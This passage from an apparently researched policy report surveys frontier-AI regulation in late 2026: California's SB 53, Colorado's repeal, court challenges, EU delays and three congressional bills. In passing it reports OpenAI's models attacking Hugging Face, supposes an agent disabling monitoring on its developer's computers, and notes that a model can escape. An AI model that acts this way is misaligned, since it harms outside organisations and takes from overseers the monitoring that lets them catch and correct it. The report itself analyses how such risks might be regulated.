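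The small number of covered companies does not fully explain why frontier duties have fared better than Colorado's impact assessments, since SB 1047 also applied to few developers and was vetoed. A few rich developers can also organise against a bill more easily than thousands of employers can.

#### Familiar duties

SB 53 differed from SB 1047 mainly by following existing practice more closely. Anthropic told the legislature in its letter of support that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS likewise finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that matched industry practice became law.

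Legislators can avoid opposition by requiring what the leading companies already do. Such duties still set a legal minimum, but legislators cannot expect them to change those companies much.

The Illinois audit is an exception to the pattern. Seven weeks after Colorado's repeal, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, which includes the kind of audit California had dropped. So state legislators can sometimes go beyond existing practice, at least once the rest of a law has become familiar.

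#### Support from developers

Anthropic's support made it harder for opponents to call SB 53 unworkable, but that support may have been as much a result of the bill's light duties as a cause of its success. Anthropic's letter contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier attempt. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but later backed the New York and Illinois laws.

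Developers also disagreed with one another. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted a 60-day period to correct violations before any penalty. SB 53 has no such period, but Colorado's replacement act does.

#### A different kind of harm

Algorithmic discrimination has become a partisan issue in the United States. According to Jenner & Block, Justice Department officials described their intervention in Colorado as part of a campaign against "woke ideology". They would find it hard to attack a report on biological weapons in those terms. An earlier version of SB 53 passed the California Senate 37 to 0, and RAISE also had bipartisan support.

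This difference helps explain why the Justice Department chose Colorado for its first case. It does not explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because both bills dealt with the same catastrophic harms. His own involvement may have mattered more, since he had commissioned the report behind SB 53 and a second veto would have been awkward. Polis, by contrast, had regretted parts of Colorado's act from the day he signed it.

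There are too few laws to tell how much each factor contributed, but at least one American state still accepts impact assessments. California's privacy rules began requiring deployers to write risk assessments in January 2026, four months before Colorado's repeal. These rules are part of an established privacy law with its own agency, so opponents had no single new AI act to attack.

### Could Congress override the states?

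Congress has the clearest power to end the state duties, because a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject. It considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025 but dropped it. EPIC notes that Polis supported the moratorium, although 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it.

Trump's executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue states and try to withhold money from them, but it cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state rules, but Congress had not passed one by early December. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so Congress is less likely to replace the state duties with something weaker soon.

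The administration's position has also shifted a little. CSIS reports that officials considered mandatory government review of models like Anthropic's Mythos after the company restricted its release in April because of its hacking ability. The order that followed in June was voluntary, but a government that asks developers for early access to dangerous models has less reason to treat every safety document as needless paperwork.

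CSIS sees the state laws as a possible blueprint for a federal law that overrides them. Congress could also weaken the state laws this way, by adopting the text of the mildest, SB 53, and barring states from asking for more. Frontier developers would still have to write frameworks and risk reports, but Illinois would lose its audit requirement and New York its power to demand further disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes such a standard and wants a federal agency that can set minimum safety measures.

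A federal law could coexist with California's. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, so developers would not have to report the same event twice.

### Could the courts strike the duties down?

xAI's four claims against Colorado are not equally useful against SB 53. The equal protection claim has little to attach to, since SB 53 does not regulate how a model treats people of different races or sexes. A claim about burdens on interstate trade could apply to any state law that affects companies elsewhere, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork. A due process claim could target vague terms such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", whose meaning was already in doubt after the attack on Hugging Face.

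The First Amendment claim is the most serious because SB 53 makes a company publish its views on risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by imposing a comparable duty, which made online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful content. A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 also forces it to give opinions on disputed dangers, including what a model might tell its users.

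California would have several answers. The appeals court was concerned that the state was using businesses to restrict lawful content for children, while a risk report describes how a company tests a product and protects it from theft. Courts also tend to be more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose facts about a product. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is stronger too. But a court might uphold the duty to report incidents but not the duty to publish assessments, because assessments contain more judgement.

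No court is known to have ruled on such a challenge to SB 53. A company that brought one now might struggle to get the law suspended quickly. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on technology that creates realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the ban was signed to sue. He did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed. Frontier developers have complied with SB 53 for eleven months, so a claim of urgent harm would sound less convincing from them.

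The two xAI cases also show how much depends on the attorney general. Minnesota opposed the company's request and kept its law in force while the case continued, whereas Colorado agreed to a pause. California's attorney general has just sued OpenAI, and his office seems likely to defend the state's main frontier law.

### What has Europe delayed?

To simplify rules for business, the European Union's institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software. These requirements include a duty on public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. The AI Office's powers over frontier developers still began on schedule in August.

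The EU therefore made a choice similar to the American states', postponing a duty on many deployers while keeping one on a few developers. A delay is less drastic than a repeal, but Colorado also delayed its act before repealing it. The frontier duties are more secure, but not fully secure. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and CSIS reports heated disputes over its provisions on outside evaluation. A future revision could weaken the code without repealing anything in the Act.

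### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

The proposal addresses late documentation, which was also a problem in Canada's early assessments. Monitoring during training could detect harm that occurs before a public risk report is due.

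OpenAI defined an incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An agent that disabled monitoring on OpenAI's own computers might not count, though such behaviour could be the best warning of a later attack. The proposal, as The Next Web describes it, also leaves the company to judge its own monitoring. New York City's experience suggests that companies will comply unevenly with a duty nobody checks.

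In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says expensive requirements could give OpenAI a "moat" against smaller rivals. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies could not absorb such costs. California could address this objection by applying the new duties only to companies above the existing revenue threshold, though a small company's model can also escape.

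Nathan Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request. He thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before it is released. The request came so late in California's legislative session that it had little chance of succeeding that year.

### What California's advisers and governor want

In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks what they say. They argue that California now needs better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own research.

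Better evaluators would address the lack of skilled checking that the comptroller found in New York City, and fuller incident reports would help Cal OES learn about near misses. But a developer could still faithfully follow a weak framework. Singer and colleagues accept this risk because they think rigid rules could quickly become outdated. They consider how much detail California expects in a framework to be one of the state's important early choices. Stricter expectations about that detail would reduce the risk without setting fixed test scores.

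The recommendations that the Governor of California released eight days later go further. Baseline standards would limit a company's freedom to write its own rules, and tests during training would give outsiders evidence before release. The state would still be short of qualified staff, and the public would depend on officials to read the confidential reports.

Several of these ideas come from SB 1047. Kuang observed that the September order that led to them also drew on that bill. CSIS had concluded from laws and bills up to June that SB 1047's shutdown requirement, the "kill switch", had lost support. By November, the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 wanted the state itself to be able to order a shutdown. The summer's incidents had made the risks that SB 1047 was meant to address look less speculative.

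The same governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September. OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance opposed them because it feared California would create its own separate system of standards. Opponents of SB 53 made the same objection and will probably make it again when the November recommendations reach the legislature.

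### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Weakness it addresses | Weakness it leaves |
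|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and power to block a model, without binding federal safety standards | Officials who can read documents but not test the claims in them | Developers still largely write the standard they must meet |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Documents that no decision depends on | A model that the company never releases may not need approval |
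| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Reliance on the company's own summaries | The evaluators need rare skills and could grow too close to the company |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to fixing box-ticking, because a developer would have to convince an official before releasing a model. But as with Canada's impact levels, developers would have a reason to rate the danger low, so the regulator would have to run or repeat important tests itself.

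The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators a legal right to be inside the company, which METR and OpenAI's assessors lack. Its liability rule would also give developers a reason to prevent harm even if nobody read their documents. But, like the lawsuits against OpenAI, the rule could make developers less candid. Congress could reduce this effect by giving developers some credit in court for reporting problems promptly.

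None of the proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and any bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin around September 2028. Until then, regulation of any models the companies built would be left to the states.
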